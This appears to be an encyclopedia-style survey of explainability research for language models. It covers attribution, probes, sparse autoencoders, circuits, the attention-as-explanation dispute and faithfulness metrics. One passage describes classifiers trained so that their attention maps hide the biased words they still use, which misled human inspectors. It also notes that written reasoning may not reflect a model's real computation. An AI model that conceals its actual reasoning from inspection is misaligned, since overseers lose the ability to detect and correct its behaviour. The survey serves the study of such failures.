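# Debates on the goals and progress of explainability research for language models

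## What it means to explain a language model

Explainability research tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. Many authors use "interpretability" to mean the same thing. This research is needed for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because nobody writes the rules by which they turn a question into an answer. Developers design a training procedure, which adjusts up to billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Whatever methods the model has learned are somewhere in those numbers. Researchers have proposed many ways to find these methods, but they disagree about what would count as finding them.

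### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified,

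$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from the text so far, and numbers called attention weights set how strongly the model draws on each position. The feed-forward term works on one position at a time, through units called neurons. All these intermediate values are the model's activations. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities.

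A language model outputs probabilities without giving reasons for them, and the activations that produce them carry no labels. One can ask the model to explain itself, but it generates its answer by the same next-token process as any other text. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. It reports two paths running in parallel, one that approximates the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The paper suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

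### Kinds of explanation

Suppose someone gives a model the film review "The cast is wonderful, but the plot is dull and I left early" and asks whether it is positive or negative. The model's most probable next token is "negative". Researchers have at least five kinds of explanation for this.

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method is to delete a token and measure the change. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as the output's probability given the full text minus its probability without the token. If "negative" has a probability of 0.95 for the whole review and 0.70 without "dull", then "dull" scores 0.25. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a token's vector, or fit a simple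 model to the large model's behaviour on variants of the same review. One tool surveyed in *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to tweets and charts how far, and in which direction, each word moves the output. Some researchers have used the attention weights directly as scores.

Deletion scores have weaknesses. Deleting a word can leave a sentence people wouldn't write, such as "The plot is and I left early," so the model's response to it may be poor evidence about the original. Single-word scores also can't show that "but" matters here because of what comes before and after it. Some methods therefore score pairs of words or pairs of phrases instead, as Sun (2026) recounts in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

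A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. For the film review, researchers would run the model on many positive and negative sentences, save the activations at some layer, train the probe to tell the two groups apart and test it on new sentences. High accuracy means that information about sentiment is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it, and a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself. One check is to train the same probe on randomised labels and see how much worse it does. Another is to change the activations and see how the model's output changes. Ferrando and colleagues report work in which shifting the activations along the probe's sentiment direction was enough to make a model generate text of the opposite sentiment.

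Probes need a researcher who has already thought of the concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not, and they address a further difficulty, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, work from the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons, by assigning each feature a direction in the space of activations. To find the directions they train a second, much simpler network. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a list of coefficients $c$, none of them negative, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, $\hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$. The dictionary is usually larger than the vector: for activations of 512 numbers, a dictionary of twice that size holds 1,024 directions. Training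 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. It keeps the SAE from discarding information; without it, the SAE would minimize the loss by setting every coefficient to zero. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the coefficients to discourage the SAE from using many directions at once. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild each activation from an unreadable blend of hundreds of directions. The number $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The SAE could evade the penalty by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its directions to match, so Cunningham and colleagues hold every direction to a fixed length. Later variants enforce sparsity differently, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable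 Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a loss with the same two parts.

That formula contains no term for meaning. A person or another language model adds a label such as "boredom with a plot" afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, uses sentiment to illustrate three different claims that such a label can cover. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, it may allow a researcher to steer the sentiment of what the model writes, or the model may use it in making its own decision. Each claim needs its own test. Even a successful edit can mislead, because it may change the answer through a process that the model does not normally use. Studies of what SAEs are useful for have reached conflicting results.

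A circuit is a set of components inside the model that together carry out a task. Researchers usually look for one with activation patching, which means running the model on two inputs, copying an activation from one run into the other and checking whether the output changes. With the film review, they could copy activations from a run on the same text with "gripping" in place of "dull" and see which ones change the verdict. Anthropic's researchers used a similar method on a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represents Texas, and when they replaced it with a representation of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Even for prompts of only tens of words, understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. Circuits are a main concern of mechanistic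 interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts and computations that produce a model's behaviour, though researchers dispute what the term covers.

The last kind is text that the model writes itself. It may come after the answer ("negative, because the reviewer found the plot dull") or before it, in which case researchers call it chain-of-thought (CoT). When the reasoning comes first, it becomes part of the input from which the model computes its answer, so it can influence the answer, but it may not. CoT began as a way to get better answers, as Sun points out, and was later also used as an explanation.

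Apart from CoT, these are mostly post-hoc explanations of models that weren't designed to be explained. The alternative is to design models from the start so that people can follow how they work. For a long time, such models were too weak for complex language tasks, but according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), recent designs have eased the trade-off between interpretability and performance.

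### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can fail in two separate ways, by being unfaithful or by being implausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

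Deleting "dull" from the review might not change the model's label. The model may have learned to label any review containing "but" as negative, because most such reviews in its training data were negative. A second system, trained on explanations that people have written, could still produce the explanation "The reviewer finds the plot dull and walks out." Readers would probably accept this explanation, even though it is false as an account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of system as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness, since it is trained to produce text that resembles human explanations, whether or not that text matches what the classifier computed.

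By contrast, an attribution map that puts nearly all the weight on "but" is faithful, though most readers would take it for a malfunction. A developer would still prefer it, because it helps them predict that the model will also get "Slow to start, but a joy" wrong.

The truth in this invented case is stipulated, but Sun notes that a real model's reasoning has no observable ground truth to compare an explanation against, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions. Sun also distinguishes a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone do what they set out to do. This raises the questions of what people's goals are and whether everyone needs faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to evaluate on its own.

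### What explanations are for

The confusion about purposes is older than today's language models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it stood for several distinct ideas. Some authors meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works. In the strictest sense, a person could step through the whole calculation. In weaker senses, a person might understand each part separately, or might only have guarantees about the training algorithm. (Lipton called the strictest sense "simulatability", a word later authors use for how well a person can predict a model's output after seeing explanations of it.) Other authors meant post-hoc explanation, which may be useful without revealing the mechanism.

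After separating these meanings, Lipton argued that a linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. This challenged the common opinion that linear models, which just add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton also warned that people who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy their audience may produce plausible but misleading ones, deliberately or not.

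The motives Lipton found were trust, the search for causes, performance in new conditions, useful information for decision-makers, and fairness. They all involve a gap between the score a model gets in training and what people care about in use. For example, a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct in its data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, it would have withheld the care that had kept asthma patients alive.

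Researchers on language models give much the same list of motives today, with safety more prominent, but different goals call for different explanations. A developer debugging the review classifier needs to know how it really treats the word "but", even if the answer is embarrassing, and how many other reviews this affects. A user deciding whether to trust this one label needs only a short explanation, provided it is less persuasive when the label is wrong; an explanation that raises trust in right and wrong labels alike does harm. Scientists may not be interested in the individual review at all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts research into why a model made a particular decision with research into how it solves a general class of problems, and places mechanistic interpretability in the second group. The paper's safety goals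 include monitoring a system for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour and predicting what it will do in new situations. A word-by-word account of one film review is of little help with these. For legal purposes, an applicant whose loan application was rejected by a model would need the reasons for that decision, in a form open to challenge. Lipton observed in 2016 that explanations under the European Union's proposed "right to explanation" would have to make claims that someone could show to be false, and that little published work dealt with this.

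*Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) calls interpretability a poorly defined concept until one has named the problem and the audience. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), an early position paper that researchers still cite, takes a similar view. It defines interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a person can follow. It argues that people need such explanations when they cannot fully write down what they want from a system, as with fairness, or cannot test every case, as with safety. In its example of machines that sort mail by postal code, people need no explanation because the task is well understood and mistakes do little harm.

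Their lasting contribution is a scheme of three levels at which to evaluate an explanation:

| Level | Who takes part | What it would look like for the film review |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real task | Analysts who correct the model's labels for a living find more of its errors with the explanations than without |
| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Volunteers see a review and an explanation and predict the model's label, whether or not that label is right |
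| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program checks a formal property, such as how few words the explanation uses |

Evidence is easier to gather at the lower levels of the table, but it is also more indirect. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered the bottom level most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the formal property corresponds to something that benefits them. Much later work relies on such properties, including the sparsity penalty of an SAE. A handful of active features should be easier to read than hundreds, but a low penalty doesn't show that those features mean anything to a reader.

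In 2020, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* credited both papers with trying to clarify definitions and aims, and turned to how researchers should test their claims. Both subjects are still unsettled. Open questions include what explainability research should aim at if a developer, a loan applicant and a safety team need different things from it, whether published explanations show what their authors claim, and how to measure progress when no one can look up how a model really reached its output.

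## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Reading a model's attention weights is the form of feature attribution that takes the least computation, because the model computes them anyway. In 2016 Li and colleagues wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace, one of whom had previously presented attention as an aid to interpretability, quoted that sentence as the common view and tested it in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019).

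### Why the weights looked like explanations

The models they tested were mostly small classifiers with a single attention layer, simpler than the transformers behind today's chatbots, which have many. For each word $t$ of a text, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM computes a vector $h_t$. It reads the text forwards and backwards, so $h_t$ carries information about the words on either side as well as about word $t$. The attention layer then scores each vector and turns the scores into weights:

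$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

The model learns $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ in training. $Q$ stands for a second text, such as the question in question answering, and a classifier of film reviews can do without it. The weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to 1. The classifier uses them to average the vectors, and converts the average into a probability:

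$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is another learned vector and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Attention weights are appealing as explanations because each word has one weight, the weights add up like shares of responsibility, and everything the classifier uses passes through the weighted average. Bastings and Filippova (2020) recall in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that in machine translation, the source words a model attended to were often translations of the word it was producing. But although a heatmap shows $\alpha_t$ as the colour of a single word, the model multiplies $\alpha_t$ by a vector that may hold information from the whole text.

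### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They also reasoned that different weights should give a different prediction, because otherwise two conflicting sets of weights would explain the same output equally well.

They trained classifiers on film reviews (long ones from IMDB and single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), tweets about drug side effects, news articles, and hockey and baseball posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection. In two medical tasks, the model had to recognise diabetes or tell chronic from acute anaemia using hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models to answer questions and to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

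To check the first property, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by deletion score, which they call leave-one-out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The mean $\tau$ between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on IMDB, so the two rankings agreed on roughly 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 Newsgroups it was about 0.1. Between attention and leave-one-out, the mean $\tau$ was about 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups.

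The BiLSTM mattered a great deal. With an "averaging" encoder, which computes each $h_t$ from word $t$ alone, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 on both collections. This is expected, because in such a model a word's content can reach the output only through its own weighted vector.

Low values of $\tau$ could also come from noise, because the measure counts every pair of words, including unimportant ones whose order is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this. But the same noise affects comparisons between gradients and leave-one-out, and $\tau$ between those two was on average at least 0.2 higher than between either one and attention. Attention might still pick out the few most important words correctly and rank the rest badly.

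To test the second property, they kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed the weights. First they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in output. Many predictions barely changed, even where one word had held most of the attention. Predictions for patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in the summary are strong evidence of the disease, and predictions changed a lot when the weight was moved to other words.

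"Attention is not Explanation" also searched for "adversarial" attention weights, as different as possible from the learned ones, that would keep a classifier's output within 0.01 of the original. It measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

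"Attention is not Explanation" gives the example of an IMDB review that calls a film "a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention fell mainly on "waste". A search for different attention weights that would produce nearly the same output moved the attention to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The paper argues that "both waste and was cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the prediction.

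An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the negative sentiment through the whole review, so that $\theta \cdot h_t$ is $-4.6$ at every position. The weighted average is then $-4.6$ whatever the attention weights are, and the predicted probability is $\sigma(-4.6)$, or 0.01. Now suppose an averaging encoder gives $-10$ for "waste" and 0 for every other word. A weight of 0.46 on "waste" again produces $-4.6$ and a probability of 0.01, but moving that weight to "was" produces 0 and a probability of 0.5. The attention weights therefore show which word mattered only in the second model.

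### "An explanation" and "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the experiments with altered weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, and the rest of the model has learned to work with them. Jain and Wallace replaced these weights with numbers that no trained model had produced. They also searched for adversarial weights separately for each review. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep a single output fixed, and its success was unsurprising. Jain and Wallace had admitted that their adversarial weights might be ones the attention layer was unlikely to produce.

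Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection concerned the word "explanation". They held that attention offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding a second one does not refute the first. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a prediction can have several, and judging them requires asking people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that if an explanation has to be faithful, the test with altered weights makes sense in principle, because when very different weights give the same prediction, the weights do not show how the model got from input to output.

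The distinction is valid, but it helps little with the review above. In a review with the words "dull" and "waste", either might be enough for a negative label, so a heatmap that shows only one of them would be incomplete but not wrong. In the review above, "was" is not a plausible reason for the label, and it could support the prediction only because its vector held information from other words.

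Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on the two-class tasks. They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by forcing the BiLSTM classifiers to weight every position equally. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, the collection of news articles. They dropped 20 Newsgroups and AG News, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This somewhat weakens the most striking result in the earlier paper, the correlation of 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups.

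Next they retrained the same classifier from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without deliberate manipulation. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely from run to run for patients without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that a search could find different weights there.

In the third test they trained an adversary properly. A second model $a$ learned to imitate the predictions of the base model $b$ while moving its attention away, by minimising

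$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the distance between the two models' predictions and the second the divergence between their attention weights, with $\lambda$ setting how much the divergence counts. The model has to produce its unusual weights itself, using one set of parameters for every text. On IMDB it reached an F1 of 0.905, with predictions about 0.02 away from the base model's on average and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615. Moving almost nine tenths of a review's attention onto words that previously had none would give the same divergence. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that results like this support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they thought the original search made it look considerably easier than it is.

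The last test was a diagnostic. They trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and gave it attention weights from elsewhere as a fixed guide. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The BiLSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
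| The trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB, but not on anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the original weights. So learned attention picks out words that carry information about the label, and is not arbitrary.

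The diagnostic measures how useful the attention weights are to a different network, which does not establish that they are faithful. A dictionary of sentiment words might also be a useful guide for that network, but it would not show how the BiLSTM reached its prediction. The trained adversary is the more relevant test of faithfulness, and its results mostly favoured Jain and Wallace. They had shown that in BiLSTM text classifiers, a heatmap of attention is poor evidence that the highlighted words caused the prediction. Their title, "Attention is not Explanation", is a much broader claim, and the results from their own averaging encoder count against it.

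### Words, vectors and the choice of method

Even if attention fails as a ranking of words, it could still rank the vectors $h_t$ correctly. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this weaker claim in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its label. The tasks were to sort questions by topic and to sort film, product and business reviews by rating.

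In some of their models, the final attention layer weighs whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Removing the highest-weighted sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one, as it should. But in at least 84% of the documents in each collection, neither removal changed the label.

Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of a ranking downwards until the label changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Attention usually beat a random order but often lost to a ranking by gradients, here the sensitivity of the decision to each attention weight. In every model whose encoder mixes context into the vectors, the gradient ranking required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Without the encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Ranking by the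 product of weight and gradient was often better still. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly finds that newer methods combining gradients with attention generally explain better than attention alone.

Mixing by the encoder is one reason attention misleads. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) identify another, combinatorial shortcuts, in which the pattern of attention can itself carry information to later layers. For instance, a model might attend to a comma in negative reviews and to a full stop in positive ones. Later layers could then infer the label from which mark received attention, and the heatmap would highlight punctuation.

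In 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers used attention to explain predictions when other methods had been designed for that purpose. Most papers in the dispute were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and their implied reader was a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Gradient and deletion methods follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while attention reflects one point along the way. Researchers were already judging attention by its agreement with gradients, so they could have used the gradients directly. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model.

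Bastings and Filippova did not claim that these other methods are reliable. Some give strange results, and no list of word scores can fully describe a deep network. They also accepted that attention could be useful in other roles. In one experiment they cite, people did a task faster when they saw attention weights that researchers had trained to match human judgements.

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature that followed from the two 2019 papers. They replied to Bastings and Filippova that models learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if it could also explain, and that the dispute had led people to develop better forms of attention. Some of these train the BiLSTM to keep each vector closer to its own word, which addresses the cause of the problem. Others train attention to match what people highlight, which mainly makes attention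 more plausible but often improves accuracy too.

Training attention maps to look plausible can make them misleading. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues built gender-biased classifiers and penalised them for attending to words such as pronouns. The models kept using those words, but the attention maps no longer showed it, and people who looked at the maps thought the models were unbiased. A similar dispute later arose over the reasoning that language models write out.

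According to the review, the answer also depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues had found that altering attention does little harm when a model classifies a single text, but a lot when it translates a text or compares two. In those tasks, attention also agrees better with other measures of importance. The 2019 experiments had mostly used single-text tasks, where attention matters least.

Bibal and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues, which compared several attribution methods and found only slight agreement between any of them. This result casts doubt on the one point on which both sides had agreed. If gradients and other attribution methods disagree among themselves, attention's disagreement with gradients is only weak evidence against it. The contrast between encoders is harder to dismiss, as is the success of the trained adversary, which doesn't depend on comparison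 with a second method. How to evaluate faithfulness was still an open question in 2022, although Jacovi and Goldberg had proposed measuring it by degrees.

### Attention in today's transformers

*LLMs Explain't* (2026) points out that many studies and visual tools still treat attention weights as a measure of one token's influence on another. But a transformer has many sets of attention weights rather than one, because each layer contains several attention mechanisms, called heads, side by side. Even a small model such as LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads, or 512 sets of weights. Each layer also mixes more context into the vectors, as the BiLSTM did.

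Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the simplest case, a sentiment classifier with one layer of $K$ heads. Its output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t \alpha_t^{(i)}\,\big(W^{(i)} v_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where $v_t^{(i)}$ is the vector that head $i$ takes from position $t$ and $W^{(i)}$ turns it into a push towards a positive or negative label. A heatmap shows $\alpha$ and leaves out the bracket. The bracket can be close to zero, in which case a large weight has no effect, or negative, which a heatmap cannot show because attention weights are always positive. In their example, averaged attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in the text, and the gradient and perturbation methods all disagreed. Lopardo and colleagues side with those methods, though they also list their weaknesses.

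Some heads are nevertheless informative. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), the attention of a single head from a circuit that answers questions about a passage identified the source of an answer better than several other attribution methods did. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts other cases in which the heads with the highest average weights were not the most important. Researchers therefore need a way to identify the informative heads.

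Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn this from deletions. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to $s$ while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ says how far to trust that head. To find these coefficients, they take 2,000 training examples, delete random parts of each input 32 times and record how the probability of the model's answer changes. The coefficients that best predict those changes then serve for new texts without further deletions.

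In one example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and states the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends to the three distances in the report, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others attend to unrelated passages. Averaging attention across all heads gives the top score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 gives high scores to the relevant tokens, and so does the computationally intensive method of making 256 deletions for this one text.

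Across summarisation and question answering, AT2 predicted the effect of deletions about as well as methods that need many deletions for every new text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. Once trained, it takes less than half the time of one run of the model. This is a better reply to Bastings and Filippova than convenience was in 2020, because gradients and deletions take a lot of compute for large models and long texts. But using AT2 still means accepting their main point, because deletions are the standard of truth and attention is a way to predict their effects with less compute. Any flaw in deletion as a test therefore also affects AT2.

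Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether changing attention changes how well small language models use context. They made the models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model retain context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B got no better at using context, and LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones. Dangal and Shakya call average attention "descriptive rather than prescriptive" because, in their view, a preposition helps through the information in its vector, and extra attention does not add to that information.

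The evidence for such a general conclusion is thin. Dangal and Shakya ran the LLaMA models from only two random seeds, and confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back. They also altered all heads equally, which could hide the effect of a few important ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies too, since none of these models had learned to work with the altered weights.

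Detectors of faked speech show more neatly why each model needs its own test. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compares the attention that parts of a detector receive with the effect of intervening on them. In one benchmark setting, the two had a correlation of 0.62. In another, the same attention mechanism showed no significant correlation ($-0.28$), and attention kept going to a branch of the network whose removal reduced the error. The attention maps were numerically stable in both settings, so a user could not have detected this problem from the maps alone.

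## The proposal to make faithfulness the standard

The two sides in the attention dispute tested faithfulness in different ways and had no agreed definition that could show which test was right. Jacovi and Goldberg thought explainability research in general had this problem. Many of the papers they reviewed confused faithfulness with plausibility, and most did not name the property they were evaluating. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this dangerous. If a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but unfaithful explanation for it, the judge may decide on the defendant's freedom for a reason that played no part in the prediction.

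Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to evaluate faithfulness without asking people how good an explanation is. Anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Everyone else can only judge whether it looks reasonable. They also rejected tests that rely on people's own answers or reasons, because explanations that resemble a person's thinking score well on such tests, while an accurate explanation of a model's foolish mistake would score badly.

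They also rejected improved user performance as evidence of faithfulness, using a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the heatmap looks sensible, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though none of the heatmaps accurately explains the model's behavior.

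These rules still allow Doshi-Velez and Kim's experiment in which volunteers predict a model's label from an explanation, because the result doesn't include the volunteers' opinion of the explanation.

### The assumptions behind existing tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness relied on three assumptions, which they described without endorsing.

Under the "model assumption", two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary tests attention in this way. But the assumption is false for ordinary computer programs, since one program can add 36 and 59 by carrying the one and another can look up the sum in a table. The adversary was a separate network with its own parameters, so its attention may have differed because it worked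 differently. Its success is therefore weaker evidence against attention than it first appears.

Under the "prediction assumption", a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights under this assumption. The assumption is more useful for refuting a method than for confirming one, since confirming one would require testing a vast number of inputs. It is also hard to apply to text, which can't be changed by very small amounts. Adding "not" to a review, for example, may reverse its meaning.

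Heatmaps depend on the "linearity assumption" that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The words in "not funny" do not contribute independently, because "not" negates "funny".

Since no method satisfies these assumptions completely, a determined researcher can always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the field had fallen into an unproductive habit of looking for them. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked researchers to judge faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable only for certain kinds of input.

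They left others to work out how to measure degrees of faithfulness. Without a scale and a threshold, almost any method could be called "faithful enough". An average over thousands of cases is also little help to a defendant whose own explanation is wrong. This is a reason to prefer their suggestion of grading faithfulness by kind of input, or even case by case.

### Measuring faithfulness by erasure

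The most common way to put a number on faithfulness is to erase words and see what happens to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven collections of texts, defined two such measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label for text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation highlights. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

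where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the highlighted words alone should support the prediction almost as well as the whole text.

Take the review "The plot is dull and the jokes are not funny", and suppose a classifier gives it a 0.96 probability of being negative. One explanation highlights "dull" and another highlights "not". With invented probabilities:

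| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| not | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The review is still negative without "dull" because it complains about the jokes, but removing "not" turns that complaint into praise. "Not" is therefore the more faithful explanation by comprehensiveness, while "dull" is more faithful by sufficiency.

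Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between these two measures, and between either of them and infidelity, which checks whether a heatmap's scores predict the size of changes in the output. They argue that the two measures can disagree without either being wrong. A highlighted word may mean "the prediction depends on this" or "this is enough for the prediction". Requiring accuracy doesn't determine which claim the explanation makes, so someone has to choose, and the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

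Because a heatmap gives every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. For film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.19 with LIME, 0.14 with gradients, 0.13 with attention and 0.06 with a random order. When they compared the scores with passages that people had marked as evidence, attention did best and LIME did worst of the three methods, barely better than random. The different rankings support treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties. However, LIME had an advantage in the erasure test because it uses a similar procedure, scoring words by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text.

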